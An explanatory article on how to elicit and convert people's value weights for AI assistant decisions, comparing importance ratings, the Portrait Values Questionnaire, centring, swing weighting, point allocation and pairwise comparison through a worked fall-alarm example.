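# Eliciting weighted value priorities for AI decisions and testing whether they predict behaviour

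## What value weights are and what they are meant to do

Value weights are numbers that represent how much each of a person's values counts in a decision. Someone who cares about safety, privacy and closeness to family might give these values weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A program can then score each possible action on the same values, multiply the scores by the weights, add up the results and pick the action with the highest total. Decision analysts have long used this procedure for problems such as buying a house or siting an airport. Researchers now also apply it to AI assistants, which increasingly act for users without asking them first and so need some record of what they would want.

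An accurate log of past decisions does not by itself show how much each value counts against the others. *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical assistant that handles its user's correspondence. A student asks for a thesis extension after a family emergency. The user values consistency and has turned down such requests before, so the assistant sends a polite refusal. The user would have said yes, because the emergency was severe enough for care to outweigh consistency.

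### Values and preferences

Psychologists have never agreed on what a value is. Osman and d'Inverno (2024), in *Modelling Human Values for AI Reasoning*, compare ten published definitions, which variously describe a value as a conception, a belief, a principle or a conviction. Theorists agree much more on what values do, which is to guide behaviour by marking some actions or outcomes as desirable for a person or a group. That agreement is enough for work with weights, so a value here means something a person considers desirable across many situations and uses as a standard for judging actions.

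A preference is narrower than a value. It ranks one option above another without giving the reasons. Suppose an older woman who lives alone is choosing a device that calls for help if she falls. She might prefer a wearable alarm to a camera because she dislikes being watched, or because the wearable also works in the garden. Hegemann and colleagues put goals between values and preferences. In this example, safety is a value, getting help within ten minutes of a fall would be a goal that serves it, and the preference for one device over another comes last. Because the same preference can come from different values, an assistant given only her preference has little basis for later decisions about door locks or medical records.

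Research on AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems act in line with human values, often does not make this distinction. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 papers on value alignment and found that 79% neither defined nor described values. 82% used preferences in place of values, while 9% based values on principles. Yet 90% treated values as measurable, and 87% used some form of utility maximisation, which means giving every outcome a single number and aiming for the highest. Typically, a human rater or another language model compares two responses to the same prompt, and the researchers treat the preferred response as evidence of what people value.

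The exact percentages are uncertain. Smart and colleagues started from four much-cited papers, collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them, sorted these by citation count and kept 94 in which values were a central concern. Three of the four starting papers have "human preferences" or "human feedback" (or its abbreviation) in their titles, so the sample was likely to lean towards preferences. The readers also disagreed fairly often. They agreed 75% of the time on whether a paper defined value, but Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement expected by chance, averaged only 0.22, where 1 is perfect agreement. (Kappa tends to be low when most answers fall on one side; a version that corrects for this came to 0.50.) Other readers might well have reached a figure quite different from 79%, but they probably would not have found that most of these papers say what they mean by values, even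 though the sample excluded papers that mentioned value alignment only in passing.

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) call the underlying outlook "preferentist". They object that people construct preferences from reasons and values, so a model that starts from preferences omits the reasons. Value weights partly address this objection by including named values in the model of how a person chooses.

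### Why an order of importance

Weights make sense only if some values matter more to a person than others. The value theory psychologists use most, Schwartz's theory of basic values, defines values as ordered by importance, and holds that the trade-off among the relevant values guides action (Schwartz, 2022). It distinguishes ten values: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. These form a circle. Neighbouring values, such as power and achievement, have compatible motives, so one action can serve both, while values on opposite sides conflict. The circle has two axes, openness to change versus conservation, and self-enhancement (one's own success and dominance) versus self-transcendence (concern for others). People do hold opposing values, but they pursue them through different acts at different times. The fall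 alarm involves one of these conflicts, between security (conservation) and self-direction (openness to change).

An AI system does not have to use Schwartz's list of ten values, which leaves out privacy, for example. Osman and d'Inverno argue that designers should draw the values from the people affected, because new technologies keep making new values prominent. *ValuePilot* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a system that makes household decisions according to a user's values, uses curiosity, energy, security, happiness, intimacy and fairness. A value dimension is a value that a system treats as a separate scale. Its weight is a number representing how much it counts in a decision, and a person's weight profile is the vector of their weights on all the dimensions.

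### The weighted sum

Weights describe the person, so the system also needs action scores to reach a decision. An action score is a number that measures how far an action serves or violates one value. Luo and colleagues use a scale from -1 (strongly contradicts the value) through 0 (neutral or irrelevant) to +1 (strongly supports the value).

Scoring an action against a value requires a concrete definition of that value, and reasonable people can define it differently. Osman and d'Inverno describe an app for a mutual-aid community in which fairness means that nobody asks for more help than they volunteer. If the app is used in a community whose volunteers look after older people, that rule makes no sense, and fairness means splitting the work evenly among the volunteers. The same behaviour would then score differently on fairness even though nobody's weights had changed.

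With weights w and action scores s in hand, the total for action a is the sum, over all the values j, of weight times score:

V(a) = Σⱼ wⱼ · sⱼ(a)

The assistant picks the action with the highest V. Suppose it is choosing the fall alarm for the older woman, and the values are safety, privacy and family closeness. A camera protects her best and lets her relatives look in on her, but it intrudes on her privacy. A wearable alarm protects her less but hardly intrudes. Going without a device leaves her privacy intact but puts her at risk. The scores below and the two weight profiles are invented. Each profile gives the weights for safety, privacy and family closeness, in that order.

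| Action | Safety | Privacy | Family closeness | Total, weights 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | Total, weights 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 0.8 | -0.6 | 0.3 | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| Wearable alarm | 0.5 | -0.1 | 0 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| No device | -0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | -0.08 | 0 |

Under the first profile, the camera scores highest, with 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.3 × (-0.6) + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.40 - 0.18 + 0.06 = 0.28. If a tenth of the total weight moves from safety to privacy, the wearable alarm scores highest instead.

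Moving from the wearable alarm to the camera gains 0.3 on safety and loses 0.5 on privacy. At weights of 0.5 for safety and 0.3 for privacy, the gain and the loss are each worth 0.15 and cancel out, so family closeness, the value with the smallest weight, determines the choice. With family closeness held at 0.2, the two devices tie when safety has a weight of 0.425 and privacy 0.375. If a method of obtaining weights cannot reliably distinguish a safety weight of 0.40 from one of 0.45, the assistant cannot use it to choose between the devices. Only the relative sizes of the weights affect the ranking. Doubling all of them doubles every total and leaves the ranking unchanged, which is why people usually scale weights to add up to 1.

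The thesis extension also looks less puzzling in this form. A lecturer can refuse in a mild emergency and agree in a severe one without changing their value weights, because the severity changes the action scores: refusing violates care far more when the emergency is severe.

Adding up scores in this way assumes what decision analysts call preferential independence, which means that the value of a change on one dimension does not depend on the levels of the others. Morton (2017), in *Multiattribute value elicitation*, gives the example of a house buyer who wants extra space for parties. The space is worth having if the house is cheap, but if it is expensive the buyer can't afford parties and the space only means more cleaning. Length and quality of life are not independent in this way either, because good health for no time at all is worth nothing, so health economists multiply the two instead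 of adding them. The fall alarm would break the assumption if the woman enjoyed her family's video visits only when she did not feel watched.

Some critics doubt that values belong on a common scale. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that a person's values may be incommensurable, meaning that no rate of exchange between them exists, and they would confine this kind of modelling to narrow tasks where people are willing to make such exchanges. Smart and colleagues extend a similar charge to Schwartz's theory, which in their reading settles every conflict through one hierarchy and so ultimately treats value as a single thing. The objection has some force even in the small example, because a weight is a poor way to express a rule. Suppose the woman has a rule against cameras in her home, however much one would improve her safety. The assistant could express this by raising the privacy weight, say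 to 0.7, with 0.2 for safety and 0.1 for family closeness. The camera's score then drops to -0.23, as it should. But going without any device now scores 0.20 and the wearable alarm only 0.03, so the assistant leaves her with no alarm, although she had no objection to wearing one.

### What she says, what she would trade, what she will choose

People make three different claims about a profile such as 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and they often run them together.

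The most modest reading is that the numbers describe what the woman says matters to her. When asked about her values, she ranks safety first, privacy second and family closeness third. A questionnaire can establish this ranking, but no conclusion about cameras follows from it yet.

A stronger claim is that the weights are the rates at which she would trade one value for another. An exchange rate of 0.5 to 0.3 means that she could give up 0.5 points of privacy for 0.3 points of safety and feel neither better nor worse off. The weighted sum needs weights in this sense. Morton considers it meaningless to seek such weights by asking only which value is more important, because nobody can sensibly say whether saving money matters more than saving lives without knowing how much money and how many lives. People answer such questions anyway, but their answers do not behave as exchange rates should.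 If the safety scale runs from the least safe to the safest alarm on offer, and all the alarms are about equally safe, safety should get a small weight in this choice, however much she cares about it. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* reports two experiments in which weights from direct importance questions did not change with the range of outcomes at stake.

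A further claim is that the weights predict what a person will choose. Psychology gives a reason to doubt this even when the profile is honest and accurate. *Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports* (Skimina, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes value traits, which are what matters to a person in general, from value states, which are what matters to that person at one moment and in one setting. Someone who rates benevolence highly is more responsive to situations that call for it, but does not act benevolently on every occasion, because much depends on the situation. Researchers therefore need to measure the link between general importance and particular choices. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) does this by comparing what 1,396 people called important in an AI system with the responses they went on to reward.

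Some of these claims can easily be true of a person while others are false. The woman might say that safety comes first, agree in an interview that a camera would be worth the loss of privacy, and then choose the wearable alarm when her daughter offers her both. A profile estimated from her past purchases might forecast her next purchase well but reflect price or habit more than anything she would call a value.

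Luo and colleagues rely on all three in one system. Users rate each value from 0 to 1, which records what they say matters. The system's formula then treats a transformed version of these ratings as exchange rates to settle conflicts between values. The researchers judge the system by how well its choices match people's. A good match would support the forecast, but it would not show that the ratings were true exchange rates, since a formula can often pick the right action with weights that are only roughly right.

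A bad match is harder to interpret. The woman may regret choosing the wearable alarm and wish she had taken the camera. Her profile would then have described her values correctly but failed to predict her behaviour. Or she may have realised, with both boxes in front of her, that privacy mattered more to her than she had thought. An assistant would have to act differently in each case, but it could not tell from the mismatch alone which had happened.

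## Asking people to rate how much each value matters

The most direct way to get a weight profile is to have people read a list of values, or short statements that express values, and mark on a scale how much each one matters to them. These importance ratings take a few minutes to collect and require no record of past decisions, so an assistant can have a profile on its first day. The profile depends on how the researcher chooses the value dimensions, words the items, picks the scale and scores the answers.

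The standard instrument for Schwartz's theory is the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ). People taking the current version read 57 one-sentence portraits, such as "It is important to her to have a good time", and rate how similar each person is to them. Luo and colleagues instead asked 40 participants to rate each of ValuePilot's six values directly, with a number from 0 to 1. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* uses ratings from 1,396 people in PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023. They had used sliders from 0 to 100 to show how much they cared about attributes of AI answers, such as factuality and creativity.

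### Choosing the values and wording the items

Schwartz meant the PVQ to cover the whole circle of values. *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021) divides the circle into 19 values instead of the original ten, because later research found that people can reliably tell about that many apart. Universalism is split into three values (tolerance, concern for equality and justice, and care for nature), while achievement is not split. Luo and colleagues wanted a few values that cover life at home with little overlap, and drew on Schwartz's work and Maslow's hierarchy of needs.

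Researchers can also choose values with the technology in mind. For the survey in *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI*, Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues (2022) compiled 12 values, mostly from published ethics guidelines, and tested explanations of each in four pilot studies. Pilot participants did not understand "non-maleficence" or "beneficence" well, so the researchers replaced these terms with "safety" and "social good". They left out trust because it overlapped with transparency and accountability.

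In the PVQ, respondents compare themselves with portraits of people instead of rating values by name. Schwartz's older survey used abstract terms such as "equality" and "wealth", which assumes that people have put their values into words and can report them. With portraits, respondents only have to recognise someone similar to themselves. Luo and colleagues returned to named values and gave participants a definition of each. Their definition of energy covers food, water, air, sleep and exercise. Participants reported how much "attention" they give each value in daily life, but the paper treats their answers as importance. The two can differ, since a man with insomnia may give sleep a lot of attention without wanting an assistant to put it ahead of his children.

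PVQ items also leave out any setting, but Schwartz notes that researchers can change the instructions to measure values at work or in the family. The slider items were specific to AI language models. Each began "It is important that an AI language model..." and ended with an attribute, such as producing factual and informative responses. The answers are useful for deciding how a chatbot should write, but of little use for deciding whether it should buy a camera.

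### Choosing the scale and the number of items

The PVQ scale has six labelled points, which *Rethinking vegetarianism* lists as not like me at all (1), not like me (2), a little like me (3), moderately like me (4), like me (5) and very much like me (6). Four of the six express some similarity because people in pretests used the positive side more often, so Schwartz put finer steps there. Ranking the values would prevent people from rating everything highly, but it would show only relative importance. Ratings also record how much someone cares about the values as a whole, and a researcher can still derive an order from them.

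A shorter PVQ has 21 items and covers the ten original values. The European Social Survey, a large repeated survey, uses it. According to Schwartz, 90% of respondents finish it in 2 to 5 minutes, compared with 4 to 8 minutes for the 57-item form. The shorter form is less reliable. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently the items for one value agree with each other and has a maximum of 1, averages 0.57 on the short form and 0.77 on the long one for the same ten values.

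Schwartz also compares how well the forms distinguish the values. All ten came out as distinct in 79% of samples with the short form and in 80% with the long one. The short form had an advantage in this comparison because its samples all had over 1,000 respondents and came from relatively developed countries, and both conditions make values easier to separate. *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test* describes factor analyses of the European data that could distinguish only seven values. Schwartz and Cieciuch (2021), in *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups*, tested the long form on 53,472 people and found that it reliably measured only 15 of the 19 values in the vast majority of groups.

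Low reliability matters less when comparing countries, where random errors largely average out, than when profiling one person. Most values on the short form have only two items, so a respondent who misreads one portrait and answers 3 instead of 5 lowers the score for that value by a whole point. Grouping values into broader categories reduces this problem. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) divided the 57 items into three blocks of 19, with one item per value in each. In a preliminary study with 100 people, scores for Schwartz's four broad groups of values from a single block correlated 0.88 to 0.97 with those from the full questionnaire. The researchers did not analyse the 19 values separately.

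The direction of the scale needs checking. In the European Social Survey, 1 means "very much like me", so *The costs of ideological prosociality* reversed the answers before scoring them. An assistant that skipped this step would rank its user's priorities in reverse order.

### Centring

Scoring begins by averaging the items for each value. These averages reflect both a person's priorities and how they use the scale, since some people give high numbers to almost everything. Suppose the older woman choosing a fall alarm rates safety 5, privacy 4, family closeness 4 and saving money 3, and her neighbour rates them 6, 5, 5 and 4. The neighbour's ratings are all one point higher, but the two women have the same priorities.

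To remove the difference, Schwartz recommends subtracting each person's mean rating over all the values. The result is a centred score:

cⱼ = rⱼ - r̄

Here rⱼ is the rating of value j and r̄ is the person's mean rating. The woman's mean is 4 and her neighbour's is 5, so both get scores of +1, 0, 0 and -1. A value that scores 0 can still be important to her, because 0 only means that she rated it at her own average.

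Centred scores always sum to zero, so none of them can change alone. If the woman later raises privacy, family closeness and saving money by a point each and keeps safety at 5, her mean rises to 4.75. Her centred score for safety then falls from +1 to +0.25, although she cares about safety as much as before. For this reason, Rahman and colleagues report uncentred means alongside the centred ones.

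Researchers disagree about whether to centre ratings on each person's mean. *Using Personal Values to Understand the Motivational Basis of Amity Goal Orientation* argues for centring because several values bear on any one situation, so what matters is how a value ranks against the others. It also cites a meta-analysis that found stronger results after correcting for scale use. *Well-being as a function of person-country fit in human values* cites evidence that centring does not properly correct for scale use and makes the items less consistent with each other. It also points out that a person's mean rating correlates with well-being, so subtracting it discards information. For an assistant that has to choose between values, the argument for relative priorities seems stronger, but the mean may still help it judge how much a user cares about the values overall.

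### From centred scores to weights

Centred scores cause errors when someone uses them directly as weights in a sum. Take the camera and the wearable alarm with their earlier action scores, and add invented scores for saving money of -0.6 for the camera and -0.2 for the wearable alarm. With weights of +1 for safety, 0 for privacy and family closeness, and -1 for saving money, the camera gets 0.8 for safety plus (-1) × (-0.6) = 0.6 for being expensive, a total of 1.4. The wearable alarm gets 0.7. If the shop raised the camera's price until its score for saving money fell to -1, the camera's total would rise to 1.8. The woman said only that saving money mattered less to her than other things, but the assistant now treats a higher price as an advantage. It also ignores privacy and family closeness, because their centred scores are 0.

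The usual way to make weights add up to 1 is to divide them by their sum, which fails here because the sum is zero. A designer has to convert the ratings in some other way, and each way assumes something about what the ratings mean. The table lists the weights for safety, privacy, family closeness and saving money, in that order.

| Conversion | Weights for the woman (5, 4, 4, 3) | Weights for the neighbour (6, 5, 5, 4) | Assumption | Device chosen |
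|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divide the raw ratings by their sum | 0.31, 0.25, 0.25, 0.19 | 0.30, 0.25, 0.25, 0.20 | A rating of 6 means twice as much importance as a 3 | Wearable alarm |
| Give points by rank (4 for the top value, 1 for the bottom, ties share), then divide by the sum | 0.40, 0.25, 0.25, 0.10 | Same | Only the order is informative, and the steps between ranks are equal | Camera |
| Subtract the lowest centred score from all, then divide by the sum | 0.50, 0.25, 0.25, 0 | Same | The lowest-rated value counts for nothing | Camera |
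| Take the exponential of each centred score, then divide by the sum | 0.53, 0.20, 0.20, 0.07 | Same | Each extra rating point multiplies the weight by 2.72 | Camera |
| Set negative centred scores to 0, then divide by the sum | 1, 0, 0, 0 | Same | Values at or below the person's average count for nothing | Camera |

The woman's same answers lead to different purchases. The exponential has the advantage of keeping every weight positive, but the factor of 2.72 is only a default. A designer could choose 1.5 or 5 instead, and the ratings give no reason to prefer any of these numbers, because nobody asked the woman how much she would pay for a given increase in safety.

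Luo and colleagues avoid negative weights by leaving their ratings uncentred. They convert each rating p with an S-shaped formula:

p′ = 1 / (1 + e^(-10(p - 0.5)))

The formula spreads out the middle of the scale, so that 0.4 becomes 0.27 and 0.6 becomes 0.73. The researchers assume that people give moderate answers even when they feel strongly. The formula also compresses the ends of the scale, where 0.8 becomes 0.95 and 1 becomes 0.99. If a user rates one value 0.8 and another 1, the difference between them shrinks from 0.2 to 0.04.

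Some systems need no numerical weights. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, gave 121 people the 21-item PVQ and used the scores to build AI advisers for dilemmas that set two values against each other. Only which value scored higher mattered, and centring cannot change that. But the method ignores the size of the gap, so a difference of a tenth of a point counts as much as one of three points.

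*Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (Poole and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) does use centred PVQ scores, from 959 US adults. A language model rates how relevant each value is to the user's question (0, 0.5 or 1), and the system multiplies the centred score by the relevance and selects the two values with the highest products. Relevance is never negative, so violating a value earns no credit. The system separately instructs the model to give low priority to values with negative scores, and its answers matched users' profiles less well without that instruction. Taken literally, the formula gives every irrelevant value a 0, which is higher than the product for any relevant value the user rated below average, so the system could select a value with no bearing on the question.

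### Faults in the ratings

Ratings tend to bunch near the top, because few people will call a good thing unimportant. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* reports mean slider ratings from 54.2, for an AI that reflects the user's values, to 89.6 for helpfulness. Factuality averaged 88.7 and fluency 86.8. Dividing the seven means by their sum gives helpfulness a weight of 0.164, factuality 0.163 and fluency 0.159, which are too close to show a clear priority. Individuals differ more than these averages do, but when someone puts several sliders near 100, the ratings show little about which of those values matter most to them.

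The researchers therefore centred each person's seven ratings and divided them by that person's standard deviation, which measures how widely the ratings spread. This makes small differences visible but also inflates them. Someone who answers 88, 90 and 92 gets the same profile as someone who answers 50, 70 and 90, though the first person may just have placed the sliders a little unevenly.

Identical ratings are easy to detect because their standard deviation is zero. In this sample, 33 of the 1,396 people gave all seven attributes the same number, and the researchers left them out of analyses that needed relative priorities. Such people may have clicked through without reading, or they may really care equally about all seven. Timing and attention checks help to distinguish the two. Jakesch and colleagues showed a warning to people who tried to submit a page in under three seconds, and excluded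 those who failed more than one attention check. An assistant can't exclude its user, so it should treat identical ratings as missing information until it has asked again.

Socially desirable answers are harder to detect. *On being better than average in values* reports that people tend to see themselves as better than average in their values, in both raw and centred scores. Centring removes only what a person adds equally to every rating. If someone adds a point to kindness and nothing to power, the extra point remains. This would produce high means and little spread for admired values, but so would a group of sincerely kind people. A better test would give the same items to people who believe their answers are anonymous and to people who expect someone they know to read them.

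A questionnaire also can't measure the weight of a value it leaves out. Nobody asked the PRISM participants how long they liked answers to be, although answer length was related to their ratings. An omitted value shows up when people's choices follow a feature that none of the rated values explains. Luo and colleagues let participants report such gaps by including an "Other Values" column in the form where they marked which values each action in a practice scenario represented.

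### Splitting a value in two

Even a complete list of values can distort the weights. In *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988) had people assign weights in value trees, which are diagrams that break broad objectives into specific attributes. Every tree had the same three objectives, but the total number of attributes varied from three to six. People gave significantly more weight to the parts of the tree that had more detail. The bias appeared with several weighting methods, though it was somewhat weaker with those that derived weights from judgments of whole options. The researchers attributed it to salience, meaning that people think more easily of aspects that are spelled out.

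*Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* proposes a different mechanism, in which people start by dividing the weight equally and then adjust too little. Suppose the woman's true weights are 0.5 for safety, 0.3 for privacy and 0.2 for family closeness, and she moves only halfway towards them from an equal start. Her weight for privacy starts at a third and ends at about 0.32. If privacy is instead split into "privacy from companies" and "privacy from relatives", each with a true weight of 0.15, there are four items, so each half starts at 0.25 and ends at 0.20, giving privacy a total of 0.40. If the options keep their original scores, and both halves use the original privacy score, the new weights switch the assistant's choice from the camera to the wearable alarm.

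When people rate each value separately, splitting a value into parts can raise its total weight even without any psychological bias. If someone rates safety 5 and privacy and family closeness 4 each, dividing by the sum gives privacy a weight of 4/13, or 0.31. If privacy is split in two and she rates both halves 4, its total weight is 8/17, or 0.47. Turning the 19 PVQ values into 19 separate weights would have the same effect, since universalism would count three times and achievement once. Averaging the parts of a value before computing the weights prevents this, but somebody then has to decide which values are parts of the same thing.

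*Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees* describes an experiment in which splitting an attribute could either raise or lower its total weight. The proposed explanation is that people's answers mostly reflect how they rank the attributes and only partly reflect the strength of their preferences. If so, a value ranked second might lose weight when split into two parts that each rank near the bottom. To find out whether splitting raises or lowers a value's weight in a particular list, a researcher can randomly assign some people to rate the whole value and others to rate its parts, then compare the totals.

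### Who gives the ratings

Jakesch and colleagues asked three groups about their 12 values: 743 people chosen to match the US census, 755 crowdworkers (people paid for small online tasks, often including data labelling for AI) and 175 people who work on AI. After the attention checks, 516, 607 and 140 remained. Everyone first picked the five values they considered most important for AI systems in general. They then rated how important particular values were, on a five-point scale, in scenarios such as a clinic predicting disease or a streaming service recommending films. Finally, they said which of two conflicting values developers should put first.

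In the census-matched group, 76% put safety among their top five, and over 60% chose each of performance, privacy and accountability. The crowdworkers largely agreed, though fewer of them picked accountability. AI practitioners chose safety and performance less often, and fairness, inclusiveness, dignity and solidarity more often. They also gave lower importance ratings on average. Centring the ratings would remove a difference that applied equally to every value. Such a difference could not explain the top-five result, because everyone picked exactly five values. When fairness conflicted with performance, the census-matched group was almost evenly split, while practitioners leaned more towards fairness.

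A company that set default weights by surveying its own engineers would therefore get different defaults from one that surveyed the public. It is less certain how far this holds for AI practitioners in general, because 156 of the 175 answered an open call on Twitter, the other 19 came from mailing lists at one large technology company, and the researchers relied on self-reported expertise. The practitioners were also more liberal than the census-matched group (52% against 26%), which accounted for about 27% of the difference over fairness.

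A person's weights are still hard to predict from their group. Jakesch and colleagues tried to predict the importance ratings from the scenario, the group, demographics, political leaning and relevant experience. Together these factors explained only 7% to 15% of the variation, depending on the value. Part of the rest is noise, but much of it may be real disagreement between people with similar backgrounds and political views, so an assistant that inferred its user's weights from those characteristics would often be wrong.

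## Asking people to trade one value against another

An importance rating does not specify amounts, so it cannot supply the exchange rates that a weighted sum needs. A weight that expresses such a rate is called a trade-off weight. Keeney (2002), in *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs*, defines a value trade-off as the gain on one objective that makes up for a shortfall on another, so a question meant to elicit a trade-off has to mention amounts of both objectives.

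The amounts matter because a weight multiplies a score, and a score's meaning depends on its scale. A Celsius degree is a bigger change than a Fahrenheit degree, so any rate per degree depends on which scale is used. For this reason, the UK government's guide *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024) tells analysts not to derive weights from importance alone.

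### Swing weighting

In swing weighting, people judge how much a specific change in each value matters to them. The analyst rescales each value so that the worst available option scores 0 and the best scores 1. The person then imagines an option that is worst on every value and picks the value they would most like to move from worst to best. That change, called a swing, gets 100 points. The person scores every other swing against it, giving 50 points to one that matters half as much. The analyst divides each swing's points by the total to get its weight.

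For the older woman choosing a fall alarm, the privacy swing runs from living with a camera to having no device. The safety swing runs the other way, and the closeness swing runs from having no video visits to having them. If she gives these swings 100, 80 and 20 points, her weights are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1.

| Option | Privacy (weight 0.5) | Safety (weight 0.4) | Family closeness (weight 0.1) | Total |
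|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Wearable alarm | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.55 |
| No device | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

The wearable alarm wins, although it is not the best option on any single value.

A weight of 0.1 doesn't mean that she hardly cares about her family, because the closeness swing covers only 0.3 points on the original scale from -1 to +1, while the safety swing covers 1.2. Per original point, closeness is worth 20 / 0.3 = 67 and safety is worth the same, 80 / 1.2 = 67. Converted back to the original scale, her weights are about 0.43 for privacy and 0.29 each for safety and closeness. Both sets of weights rank the devices identically, but each set can be interpreted only with its own scale.

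With three values, this takes her one choice and two comparisons. Aalto University's *Web-HIPRE Help* describes a variant that starts by giving 10 points to the least important swing instead. For groups, the UK guide calls for a trained facilitator and at least half a day for all but the simplest workshops. For an AI assistant, the main drawback is probably that the questions refer to particular options. The assistant needs the options before it can ask, and the weights go out of date when the options change.

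### When the range changes

Suppose the shop stops selling the camera. The privacy scale now runs only from the wearable alarm to no device, which is half its former range. The safety range shrinks to three quarters, and closeness no longer distinguishes the options at all. Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, gives the formula for the adjustment, which holds when value rises evenly along each scale:

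w′ⱼ = wⱼ(rⱼ / Rⱼ) / Σₖ wₖ(rₖ / Rₖ)

Here R is the old range and r is the new one. The woman's 100 points for privacy should become 50 and her 80 for safety should become 60, so the weights are 0.45 and 0.55. The wearable alarm, now best on safety and worst on privacy, scores 0.55, and no device scores 0.45. If she keeps her old weights, the wearable alarm scores 0.4 and no device scores 0.5, so the assistant would leave her without an alarm because a product she wasn't going to buy went off the market.

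People adjust their weights too little when the range of an attribute changes. Fischer's *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* includes an experiment, described in Baron's *Measuring value tradeoffs* (2000), in which participants weighed salary against holidays for a job. Salary ran from $25,000 to $35,000, while holidays ran either from 10 to 20 days or from 5 to 25. Doubling the holiday range did not raise the weight participants directly assigned to holidays relative to salary. The relative weight came closer to doubling when they used swing weighting, or when they changed the top salary until the two ranges mattered equally.

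Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, also found too little adjustment with both methods they tested, though the bias was smaller when they estimated weights by regression than when people stated ratios directly. They devised an index that is 0 for no adjustment and 1 for full adjustment. Monat lists an index of 0.17 to 0.75 for their study, with a mean of 0.34, but elsewhere in the article describes the typical adjustment as half of what it should be. For Fischer's experiments, Monat gives 0.12 for direct weights, 0.62 for swing weights and 0.63 to 0.78 for trade-off judgments.

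With two values, the index is the share of the required change in their ratio that a person makes. Once the camera is no longer an option, the woman's ratio of privacy to safety should fall from 1.25 to 0.83. The two remaining options tie at a ratio of 1, so she has to make more than 60% of the change for the assistant to choose the wearable alarm. An index of 0.62 would be just enough, but 0.34 would not.

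Trade-off judgments also have faults. Fischer found that they gave more weight to the most important attribute than the other two methods did. Baron asked 53 people how much more they would pay for a CD player or a television to save travel time. They valued a cut from 90 minutes to 30 at about $16 when buying a $90 CD player and $29 when buying a $270 television. People seem to have judged the money partly as a proportion of the price.

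One reply from decision analysts is that people are sensibly answering a different question. In *Are importance weights sensitive to the range of alternatives in multiattribute utility*, Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978) concluded from two experiments that people have a plausible range in mind and don't want to change their weights when the options change incidentally. If so, the analyst could keep importance weights and fix the scales instead. Von Nitzsch and Weber found that weights based on people's intuitive ranges were no better, but Monat objects that they never asked people where those ranges began and ended.

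Monat asked 42 students and staff at an American university to name a terrible and an excellent price for a family car, and a terrible and an excellent fuel economy, and used their answers as the ends of the scales. Participants then gave importance weights, and also swing weights for the three cars on offer. One car cost $100 less than another but had slightly worse fuel economy and style and no better performance. Swing weights ranked the cheaper car higher for 14% of participants, while fixed scales with importance weights did so for none. In a similar test with televisions, the figures were 23% and none. Monat picked cases where the range error would matter and decided which ranking was right, though a buyer could reasonably prefer to save the $100. The results do show that people can supply endpoints. Fixed scales would be useful for an assistant because the weights still apply when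 the options change. ValuePilot's scale from -1 to +1 is fixed in this way, but its users would need to know what the two ends stand for when they give their weights.

Another reply is to show people their inconsistencies. Keeney and Raiffa, whose 1976 book set out the theory behind these methods, argue that people usually feel unsure about some of their answers and can revise those without giving up anything they feel strongly about. Baron reports support from a study of health judgments. Participants raised no serious objections to the checks, and different measures agreed better after people had corrected their answers. An assistant could do the same by telling the woman that her old weights now imply no alarm and asking whether she means that.

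The British manual *Multi-criteria analysis* argues that exact weights often matter little, because many models give the same ranking across a wide range of weights. It attributes this partly to criteria whose scores rise and fall together, so that shifting weight between them changes little. An assistant deciding between conflicting values can rely on this less, and in the fall-alarm example hardly at all.

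### Point allocation

In point allocation, a person divides a fixed total, usually 100 points, among the values. This fits on one screen and produces weights that add up to 1. In the manual's invented example, a family is choosing a toaster. The father cares most about even toasting, but his daughter points out that every toaster on their shortlist toasts evenly, so they give evenness 15 points and the £12 price range 30. The family is weighting swings, meaning the differences between the toasters on each value. If they had divided the points by general importance, evenness would have come first and the points would have had the same fault as ratings.

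The fixed total prevents people from calling everything important, but it makes each answer depend on the others. The family has 15 points left when it reaches its last two criteria, so it gives them 10 and 5. Those numbers may reflect the order of the list as much as what the family wants. Sawtooth Software, which sells survey software, warns in *How Good Is Best-Worst Scaling?* that many people struggle with the task, that the results can be noisy, and that it becomes difficult with more than about ten items. Points would work reasonably well for weighing three values about alarms but poorly for Schwartz's 19.

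### Pairwise comparison

In the Analytic Hierarchy Process (AHP), which the mathematician Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s, people compare values two at a time instead of dividing up a fixed total. For each pair, they say which value is more important and by how much, on a scale from 1 (equal) to 9 (extremely more important). A program arranges the answers in a table of ratios and calculates the weights that fit them best. With n values there are n(n - 1)/2 pairs, so 3 values need 3 comparisons, 10 values need 45 and 19 need 171.

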